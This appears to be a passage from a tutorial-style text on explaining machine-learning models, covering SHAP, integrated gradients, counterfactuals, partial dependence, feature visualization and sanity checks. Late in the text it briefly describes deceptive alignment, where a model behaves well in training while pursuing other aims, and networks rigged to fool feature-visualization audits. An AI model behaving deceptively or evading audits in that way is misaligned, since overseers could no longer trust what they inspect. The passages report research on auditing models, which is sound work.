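Suppose a bank's model scores payments for fraud. A payment scores 10 if it has neither of two warning signs, 30 if it only comes from a new device (A), 20 if it is only unusually large (B), and 60 if both are true. To explain a score of 60, we have to divide a rise of 50 between A and B:

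| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 and B receives 20, which add up to 50.

On its own, A adds 20 points and B adds 10. The remaining 20 appear only when both are present, and the method assigns 10 to each. Nothing about the model makes this the right split, since neither sign produces any of those points without the other. We also can't tell from the attributions that the signs interact. A second model might score 10 with neither sign, 40 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 60 with both. In that model, A always adds 30 and B always adds 20, so the attributions are the same even though the signs do not interact.

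The difference matters if someone acts on the attribution. Suppose the bank blocks every payment that scores above 25, and the customer repeats the payment from a known device. In the first model the score falls to 20 and the payment goes through, but in the second it falls only to 30, so the bank blocks the payment again.

The equal split follows from the properties that uniquely determine Shapley values. In the classical version, the scores must add up to the whole difference (efficiency), a feature that never changes the output gets zero (dummy), a feature's score in a sum of two models is the sum of its scores in each (linearity), and features that play the same role get the same score (symmetry). Linearity lets us treat the 20 points from the interaction as a separate model. A and B play the same role in that model, so symmetry requires equal shares.

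Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version known as SHAP and justified it with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and a base value add up to the output. Missingness means that absent features get a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee claim that only Shapley values have all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that symmetry is still needed, because adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies the three. In the payment example, adding A first every time would give A 20 and B 30.

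Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and Shapley values differ mainly in how they weight the altered copies. The payment example has four possible copies, counting the original. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, each copy with one sign removed gets ½, and the copy with neither sign gets ¼. The best-fitting sum then gives A 33.3 and B 23.3, and predicts 57.8 for the original payment, which scored 60. Lundberg and Lee's weights force the sum to match the model's score exactly when all the features are present and when none are. With those weights, the fit gives A 30 and B 20, which are their Shapley values. They call this method Kernel SHAP.

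Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, exceeding a million at twenty features. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of orders or combinations, or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The payment example assumed that a warning sign could be missing. Most models need a value for every feature to run, so someone has to decide what replaces an absent one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof applies only after someone has fixed v, the rule that assigns an output to each set of features.

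One option is to take the missing values from a single reference input, called a baseline. The salary formula in the first section predicted 68,000 for a person aged 40 with 16 years of schooling. If the baseline is someone aged 45 with 12 years of schooling, for whom the formula predicts 60,000, age contributes −2,000 and schooling +10,000. If the baseline is someone aged 30 with 16 years of schooling, for whom it predicts 64,000, age contributes +4,000 and schooling nothing. The score for age changes sign even though the person and the model are the same, so an attribution is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

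Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares every feature the applicant cannot change, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could do differently. But a lender could use the same method to hide a feature's influence. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero however heavily the model relies on it.

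Another option is to average the model's output over many people. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses a conditional average, the model's expected output for people who share the known values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this form as standard and notes that it requires estimating how the features vary together, which is usually unknown. Software often avoids this estimate by drawing the missing values as if they were independent of the known ones. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which is to generate the missing values from a causal model of how the features affect each other.

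Conditional averages can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model receives x and y but outputs y². In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, and the average output is 2.5. In one very rare case, both are 5 and the output is 25. Since x is 5 only when y is 5, knowing that x is 5 is enough to predict the output. The method therefore splits the difference of 22.5 from the average equally, giving each feature 11.25. If x were a person's race, an auditor who saw only these scores might make the serious mistake of concluding that the model used it.

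The same thing happened in a test on real data, with a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten variables. Conditional averages gave those seven nonzero scores, while the baseline method gave them zero. Exact measurements cause another problem for conditional averages. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's values, any one value identifies the patient, so the first feature considered gets credit for the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Each feature comes first equally often across all possible orders, so every feature gets the same score.

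The baseline method also has a weakness, because it mixes values from two inputs and may produce a combination that never occurs, such as a ten-year-old with 16 years of schooling. The model's output for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real people. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature still has good reason to prefer a baseline, or an average over several, because features that the model ignores then always get a score of zero. Conditional averages are better suited to measuring how much our expectation of the model's output should change when we learn a person's value for a feature.

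### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

A photograph has too many pixels to test every combination of them. Gradient saliency instead measures how quickly the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the weight on a pixel shows its importance. A neural network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training uses to adjust parameters, gives all of these derivatives. The saliency map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel.

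The maps pick out objects to some extent. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in an image-recognition competition in 2013, although they had trained their network only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from examples of object locations. The maps show only the size of each pixel's effect on the score, not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower it.

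A derivative can also be zero for a decisive feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the derivative is zero and x appears irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation. Similarly, someone who is already certain that a picture shows a fire engine does not become more certain when the red gets slightly brighter, even if the red convinced them. LIME can fail in the same way if all its samples fall on the flat part of the function.

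Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by moving in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and adding up the derivatives along the way:

attribution of feature i = (x_i − b_i) × average over the path of ∂F/∂x_i

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the whole change in the output. With several features, the attributions add up to the difference between F(x) and F(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the average with 20 to 300 points on the path, and users can compare the total attribution with this difference to see whether they need more points.

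For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The first factor in the formula is then zero for any black pixel, so the method would give a black cat's blackest fur no credit even if the network recognised the cat by its colour. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros, even though the result does not correspond to any real text.

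Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. For example, a function might return the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because raising the other input would not change the output at any point on the path. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are raised from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features.

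### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who is refused a loan may care less about how much each factor contributed to their score than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling the applicant, for example, that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model.

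To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input c that minimises

λ × (f(c) − t)² + d(x, c)

where x is the original input, f(c) is the model's output for the altered one, t is the output we want, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to t. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

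They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and a score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. Which input counted as nearest depended on the distance measure, a choice that the applicant never sees. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28 and a below-average prediction. The nearest input with an average prediction was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, which is above the normal range, when distance was measured as a plain squared distance. It was a white student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 33.5 when the recommended distance was used.

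The change of race in this answer shows that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a smaller change to other features may have produced the same result. They therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which also helps when the nearest one involves something a person cannot change.

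The search does not account for how changing one input would affect others in the real world. For example, the result might be that someone needs to earn £15,000 more in the same job, when they would actually have to change jobs to earn that much. Changing jobs would reset their time with their employer, which the model might also use. With images, the same search often finds adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to see that still change the label. These are valid solutions to the mathematical problem, but they give people almost no insight into why the model recognised the original picture.

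### What one explanation can support

Local explanations are useful for investigating a single incident. If a bank wrongly blocks a payment, its staff can compute which features raised the fraud score, provided they have kept the exact input and the version of the model that processed it. They can then check those features against the records and may find, for example, that a device labeled as new was one the customer had used for years.

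The person affected can use an explanation to contest the decision. Lipton argues that for this, the explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. Counterfactuals meet the first condition well, because anyone with access to the model can enter an income of £45,000 and see whether it approves the loan. Whether the decision can then be changed depends on the bank.

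For developers, an explanation is often most useful as a source of hypotheses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and found that the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attribution scores. This prompted them to inspect the network, and they traced the identical scores to a fault in how it combined information about atoms and bonds.

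Explanations of single decisions don't support claims about inputs that nobody has examined. If a bad cue drives 1% of a model's decisions, even 20 explanations chosen at random will miss it about 82% of the time. Wachter and colleagues expect large statistical studies of a model's decisions to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

### Attribution for language models

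The basic framework has changed little since 2017. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still takes its definition of Shapley attribution from Lundberg and Lee. To apply any of these methods to a language model, someone first has to choose a number to explain. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the probability of its label, but a language model produces a new set of probabilities for every token, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens.

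Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem in 2017 with a system that translated English into German, and they explained the probability of each output token separately. The token "und" depended mostly on "and", and "morgen" mostly on "morning". For a short sentence, the result is a readable grid with a row for each output token and a column for each input token. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500 would produce half a million scores.

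Researchers can shrink the grid by treating whole sentences or documents as features. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all. Researchers can also combine the rows by adding up each feature's Shapley values across the answer's tokens. This gives the feature's Shapley value for the whole answer, because Shapley values are linear and the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. But the total can obscure the part of the answer that matters. If one wrong figure appears in a page of correct text, the scores for the page mostly describe the correct text.

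Earlier parts of an answer also become inputs to the later parts. Suppose a model reads a contract and writes that the notice period is ninety days, and then that the tenant must give notice by 1 March. Deleting the relevant clause from the prompt may make "ninety" very unlikely. But if we keep the first sentence of the answer fixed, the date may stay just as likely, because the model can work it out from "ninety". The deletion test then attributes little of the date to the clause, even though the date would have been different without it. Finding the connection requires tracing the date back to "ninety" and "ninety" back to the clause.

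The alternative is to delete the clause and let the model write a new answer. This captures the clause's full effect, but the two answers may differ in wording throughout, so the researcher needs a measure of whether they differ in substance. Models also usually choose tokens partly at random, so the researcher needs several answers to each version of the prompt. Counterfactual explanations also require a definition of what counts as a different answer, since they look for the smallest edit that changes the answer.

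Deleting one passage at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is 0.1 with neither of two documents and 0.9 with either or both. Removing just one document changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Shapley values average each document's effect over every order in which the documents can be added. Each document raises the probability by 0.8 when added first and by 0 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

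Users who cannot see a model's parameters cannot compute its gradients. They can still use LIME or Shapley values, but if a company's service returns text without probabilities, they have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. They could also ask the model for its reasons, but the reasons it writes may not describe its computation.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to the output. They add that researchers can test an attribution by removing the inputs it highlights. In the contract example, removing the notice clause could confirm that the date depends on it.

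## How can a whole model be explained, not just one decision?

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how it treats inputs in general, and explanations of single decisions may not show this, even taken together. Global post-hoc methods summarise a trained model over many inputs. Every summary leaves something out, so a reader who does not know what a method averages over can misinterpret a correct result.

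### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one input feature changes. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed it in 2001. To plot the effect of income in a loan model, a program sets everyone's income to £20,000, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on each person and averages the outputs. It then does the same for £30,000, £40,000 and so on. In symbols,

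PD(s) = (1/N) × sum over i of f(s, c_i)

where s is the value given to the chosen feature, c_i stands for the other features of person i, and N is the number of people.

Suppose a model outputs x1 × x2, where x2 is +1 or −1 with equal chance and independent of x1. At x1 = 3, the average works out like this:

| x1 | x2 | Output | Output after raising x1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
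| Average | | 0 | 0 |

The outputs cancel at every value of x1, so the partial dependence on x1 is flat at zero, even though raising x1 by one changes every output by one. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that x1 did not matter. A local explanation of a case with x2 = +1 would correctly show that raising x1 raises the output there, but taking this as a general rule would be wrong for half of all cases.

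This can happen with models trained on data too. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with one variable when a second was positive and fell with it when the second was negative. They trained boosted trees on these cases, and the partial dependence plot suggested that the first variable had almost no effect.

To remedy this, Goldstein and colleagues draw a separate curve for each case, in what they call an individual conditional expectation plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For x1 × x2, the plot would show one line sloping up and another sloping down. They also applied the method to a model of house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the individual curves diverged. When they coloured the curves by the number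 of rooms, they saw that predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and to fall with age in the others.

### Pooling local explanations

A plot with thousands of curves is hard to read, so some methods cluster similar curves and report a regional effect for each cluster, meaning an effect that is roughly uniform within one part of the input space. *RHALE* (2023) describes several of these methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly clustered attributions in 2019 to find image classifiers that relied on spurious cues.

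The method of pooling local explanations determines how much information is kept. In the product example, the local slopes average to zero, which hides the effect of x1. The average of their sizes is one, which shows that x1 matters but not in which direction. Grouping the cases by the value of x2 shows both that x1 matters and its direction in each group. These groups are easy to describe because a single variable separates them. In a model with hundreds of variables, an analyst may find two clear clusters but be unable to predict which one a new input will belong to. A behaviour that appears in three cases out of 100,000 may be too rare to form a cluster.

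### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. A program shuffles that feature's column in the dataset, so that each person receives someone else's value, and runs the model again. The importance is

average error after shuffling − average error before shuffling

In the product example, shuffling replaces x1 with another value x1′ and changes the output by (x1′ − x1) × x2. Squaring this change removes the sign of x2, so positive and negative changes don't cancel. For a model that predicts perfectly, shuffling raises the average squared error from zero to twice the variance of x1. This follows from a theorem in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). Permutation importance therefore detects the effect that partial dependence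 misses, but its single number does not show whether the output rises or falls.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, a proof in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) implies that a feature's importance is, on average, twice its squared weight times its variance. This avoids the problem with units in the salary formula. Recording age in months instead of years divides its weight by 12 and multiplies its variance by 144, so its importance stays the same.

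Shuffling, like the baseline method for Shapley values, can produce impossible combinations of features. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Partial dependence has the same weakness because it gives everyone the same value for a feature, regardless of their other features.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. They first convert each feature to a scale on which its values follow a normal distribution. They then predict the feature being shuffled from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. In their example of two variables with a correlation of 0.95, ordinary shuffling scatters points far from the data, while their method keeps them within the region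 the data covers. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

With this restriction, the score measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. Suppose the data contain each person's height in both inches and centimetres, and the model uses only inches. The centimetres determine the inches exactly, so the restricted shuffle leaves the inches unchanged, and their importance is zero even though the model relies on them. As with Shapley values, an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all must choose between unrealistic inputs and a score that depends on correlations in the data.

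### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. An analyst runs the original on a large set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains a short decision tree or a weighted sum to reproduce those outputs instead of the true answers. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the two models agree. LIME fits a similar surrogate around a single input, whereas a global surrogate has to imitate the original across all inputs.

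Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a trade-off between the simplicity of such a model, its accuracy and the range of inputs it covers. A surrogate's accuracy also depends on its form. If x1 averages zero in the product example, the best weighted sum of x1 and x2 has zero weights, so it predicts zero for every input. A surrogate that outputs x1 or −x1, depending on the sign of x2, is almost as simple and always right.

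### Feature visualization

The methods so far treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. Feature visualization is an attempt to show what a single unit inside an image network responds to. It is global in that it describes the unit's behaviour over all possible images, but it covers only that unit.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that made the technique popular, describes a program that starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. On its own, this procedure produces high-frequency patterns that look like nonsense to people but activate the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or shifting and rotating the image slightly at every step. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it less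 clear how much of a picture comes from the network rather than the constraints.

Researchers construct images instead of looking through photographs mainly to separate what makes a unit respond from what merely appears alongside it. Dog faces nearly always contain eyes, so photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. But a single constructed image can also mislead. One unit's image appeared to show the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Mixed units like this suggest that single units may be the wrong thing to describe, and researchers have since turned to learned dictionaries of features.

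Later experiments tested whether people can use the images to predict what a unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people either constructed images or photographs that strongly activated a set of units, and asked which of two new photographs would also do so. People chose correctly 82% of the time with the constructed images and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The test was easy because one of the new photographs activated the units very strongly and the other very weakly.

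Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim about causes directly. They covered one of two patches of a photograph and asked people which change would reduce the activation less. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images and about 67% with either constructed images or photographs. The constructed images helped a little, but they had no advantage over photographs in the task where they were supposed to be better.

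In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious doubt about whether a picture of what excites a unit shows how the unit works on photographs. They compared the activations produced by a constructed image of a class with those produced by photographs of the class. Through roughly the first two thirds of a standard network's layers, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for its constructed image as from those for photographs of other classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. The network was therefore processing the two kinds of image differently.

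Geirhos and colleagues also built networks to defeat feature visualization. In one network, six connected units detect whether the input is a photograph or a constructed image and respond differently to each. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. Rewiring every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They conclude that a regulator who did not train the model should not rely on feature visualization to audit it.

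Geirhos and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. For example, the same image could maximise both a unit that responds only to a perfect dog's face and a unit that responds partly to anything furry. They prove that, for neural networks in general, even seeing the images with the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee that someone can tell which extreme a new input will be closer to. The images can still often be useful, as the 82% in Borowski's experiment shows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend the technique for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

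Newer methods produce clearer pictures. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 participants found its visualizations easier to understand than those of earlier methods. This is evidence that the visualizations are plausible, but it doesn't show whether the network processes them as it processes photographs.

### Concept activation vectors

Instead of asking what a unit responds to, an analyst can choose a concept and measure whether it affects a class of outputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, do this as follows:

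1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 30 pictures of stripes, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".
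5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

The calculation in step 4 multiplies the derivative of the class score with respect to each activation by the matching entry of the vector, then adds the products. For example, if there are two activations with derivatives of 0.5 and −0.2, and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because the sum is positive, this picture counts towards the share.

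Any set of pictures gives a vector, though the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. They found that in two widely used networks, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO examples.

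The score records only the direction of each effect. A concept that strongly raised the model's output for half the pictures and strongly lowered it for the rest would score 0.5, and the test would discard it as if it had no effect. Opposite effects cancel in this count, just as they cancelled in the average in the product example. The method also cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

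### Scope and origin are independent

All these methods are post-hoc, but a global explanation does not have to be, and a local one can come directly from the form of the model. Every combination exists:

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Following one patient's path through a decision tree | Reading every curve of a small additive model |
| Post-hoc | LIME on one newsgroup post | Partial dependence plot of a neural network |

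A model can therefore be intrinsically interpretable without anyone understanding it as a whole. For example, a person can follow how the hospital readmission model reaches its prediction for one patient, but cannot take in the whole model. A neural network has no readable form, but an analyst can compute explanations of its individual decisions or of the whole network.

### Are simplified models misleading?

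Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most explanation methods are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". They compare the simple models these methods produce to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know those limits, but someone given a simplified account of a loan model usually does not know where the account stops being accurate, and may assume it describes how the model works in all cases.

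An example borrowed from Miller shows why a linear explanation fails. Someone believes that an insect with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings would not change their mind, because it may have lost one, but hearing that it has two might persuade them that it is a fly. To believe it was a spider, they would need to hear that it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for wings describes this belief, since the effect of changing the number of wings depends on the size of the change and the number of legs.

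The claim depends on the comparison with scientific models, and it fits some methods better than others. It fits the local slope in the product example, which is correct nearby and reversed elsewhere. But the surrogate that checks the sign of x2 is simple and correct everywhere, so whether a simplification must mislead depends on whether the model has a simple description. The flat partial dependence plot shows the average correctly, so it is not a failed approximation either. The mistake is reading that average as a statement about individuals.

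Another solution, from Kim and colleagues, is to make claims about a whole class from the start. They point out that local explanations of two pictures in the same class can contradict each other, whereas their score covers all the pictures in the class. But the score is a summary, so it avoids contradictions partly by leaving out the differences between pictures.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that simplified models are useful to experts who know where they fail. They say that whoever supplies such a model should test it, document the range of inputs it covers and explain why they chose that range. For people affected by a decision, they prefer counterfactual explanations. A program can compute these exactly, and they avoid giving a misleading account of the whole model because they don't try to describe it.

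### Incidents and guarantees

A local explanation can be enough to investigate an incident, even if it would be wrong about every other input. But the claim that a model will behave well on untested inputs is global, so a single exception makes it false.

For some models, the form of the function guarantees that a claim holds for every input. For example, a designer can force predicted risk never to fall as a certain variable rises, and this will be true even of inputs that nobody tests. The methods for opaque networks can't give such a guarantee because they summarise a sample. Partial dependence averages over the people in a dataset, and a concept score counts pictures that someone has collected. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing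 something else. A global summary will miss such a failure if the sample contains only the good behaviour.

High fidelity does not solve this problem. Suppose a bank's model approves 99% of payments. A surrogate that approves everything has a fidelity of 99%, but it is wrong about every payment the model blocks. A better surrogate could still miss a rare rule. Suppose the model also approves any payment with a certain reference code, however suspicious, and one payment in a thousand has this code. A surrogate that got all of these wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of fidelity. If the code appeared in one payment in a million, a random test set of 10,000 payments would have a 99% chance of containing none, and the surrogate could score 100%. The bank could measure fidelity separately on payments with the code, but only if someone suspected that the code mattered. That person could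 then run the original model on those payments, without needing a surrogate.

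## Can explanations made after training be trusted?

People ask for explanations of a network because they don't know what it computes, so they can't check an explanation by comparing it with the computation. Researchers instead test whether the explanation changes when the model changes, and whether it helps people better predict the model's behavior or make better decisions. Popular methods have failed tests of both kinds.

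### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until the whole network was random. They recomputed the saliency map after each step. A map that hardly changes during this process cannot help anyone debug the network, because it would look almost the same for a network that had learned nothing.

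Gradient maps changed when parts of the network were randomised, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to a late layer's activations instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while carrying the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed the test. The maps from both failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A developer who saw a crisp outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird, when the outline came from the photograph.

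Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the researchers took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Black pixels always score zero against a black baseline. The map of a handwritten digit on a black background therefore has the shape of the digit whatever the weights are, so someone who judges the map by its shape is mostly looking at the input.

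In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when a network is trained on random diagnoses, it cannot show how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Gradient maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

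Later work disputes how general these verdicts are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the data. Its experiments used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed on a simple network with synthetic images. The failures that Adebayo's team found are real, but they are specific to particular combinations of method, network and data.

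Developers of new methods still run the check. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report maps that change as the weights become random. Passing rules out one serious fault, but even a program that scrambled a network's weights into arbitrary scores would pass, because its output would depend on the weights. The check is still needed when a method does well on other measures, since the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that guided backpropagation did well on several of them.

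### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none compared the scores directly, because LIME's weights and Shapley values measure different things.

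Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. One is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one counts only the shared features that also have the same rank. They compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

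Some of this disagreement is harmless, as the salary formula shows. The gradient ranks schooling first, because one more year of schooling adds 2,500 to the predicted salary and one more year of age adds only 400. For a person aged 60 with 8 years of schooling, gradient times input ranks age first, because age contributes 24,000 to the prediction and schooling contributes 20,000. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures the effect of one more year and the second measures each feature's total contribution. For this formula, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the gradient, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input. On the tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within these two pairs and strong disagreement between them. Two methods may therefore agree only because they make nearly the same calculation.

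They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If the network relied on a spurious cue, users might discard an explanation that revealed the cue because it would look wrong.

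Fourteen participants said they had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven settled the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but nobody described an established procedure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

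### A limit on what attributions can reveal

An attribution from a complete method doesn't show whether increasing a feature would raise the score further. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives a score of 60 to an applicant who earns £40,000 and 50 to a baseline income of £20,000. For any model that fits these figures, a complete method must give income an attribution of +10, because the attributions have to add up to the difference between the two scores. In one such model, the score rises steadily with income, and £45,000 gets 62.5. In another, the score peaks at 65 for an income of £35,000 and then falls, so £45,000 gets 55.

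Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this problem is general in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Take any input, any feature, and two different ways the output might behave as that feature varies within some range, such as rising and falling. Someone looks at the attribution and decides which behaviour the model has, by any rule they like. Specificity is the chance that the rule is right about a model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that it is right about a model with the second, each taken for the least favourable such model. The theorem states that

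specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better.

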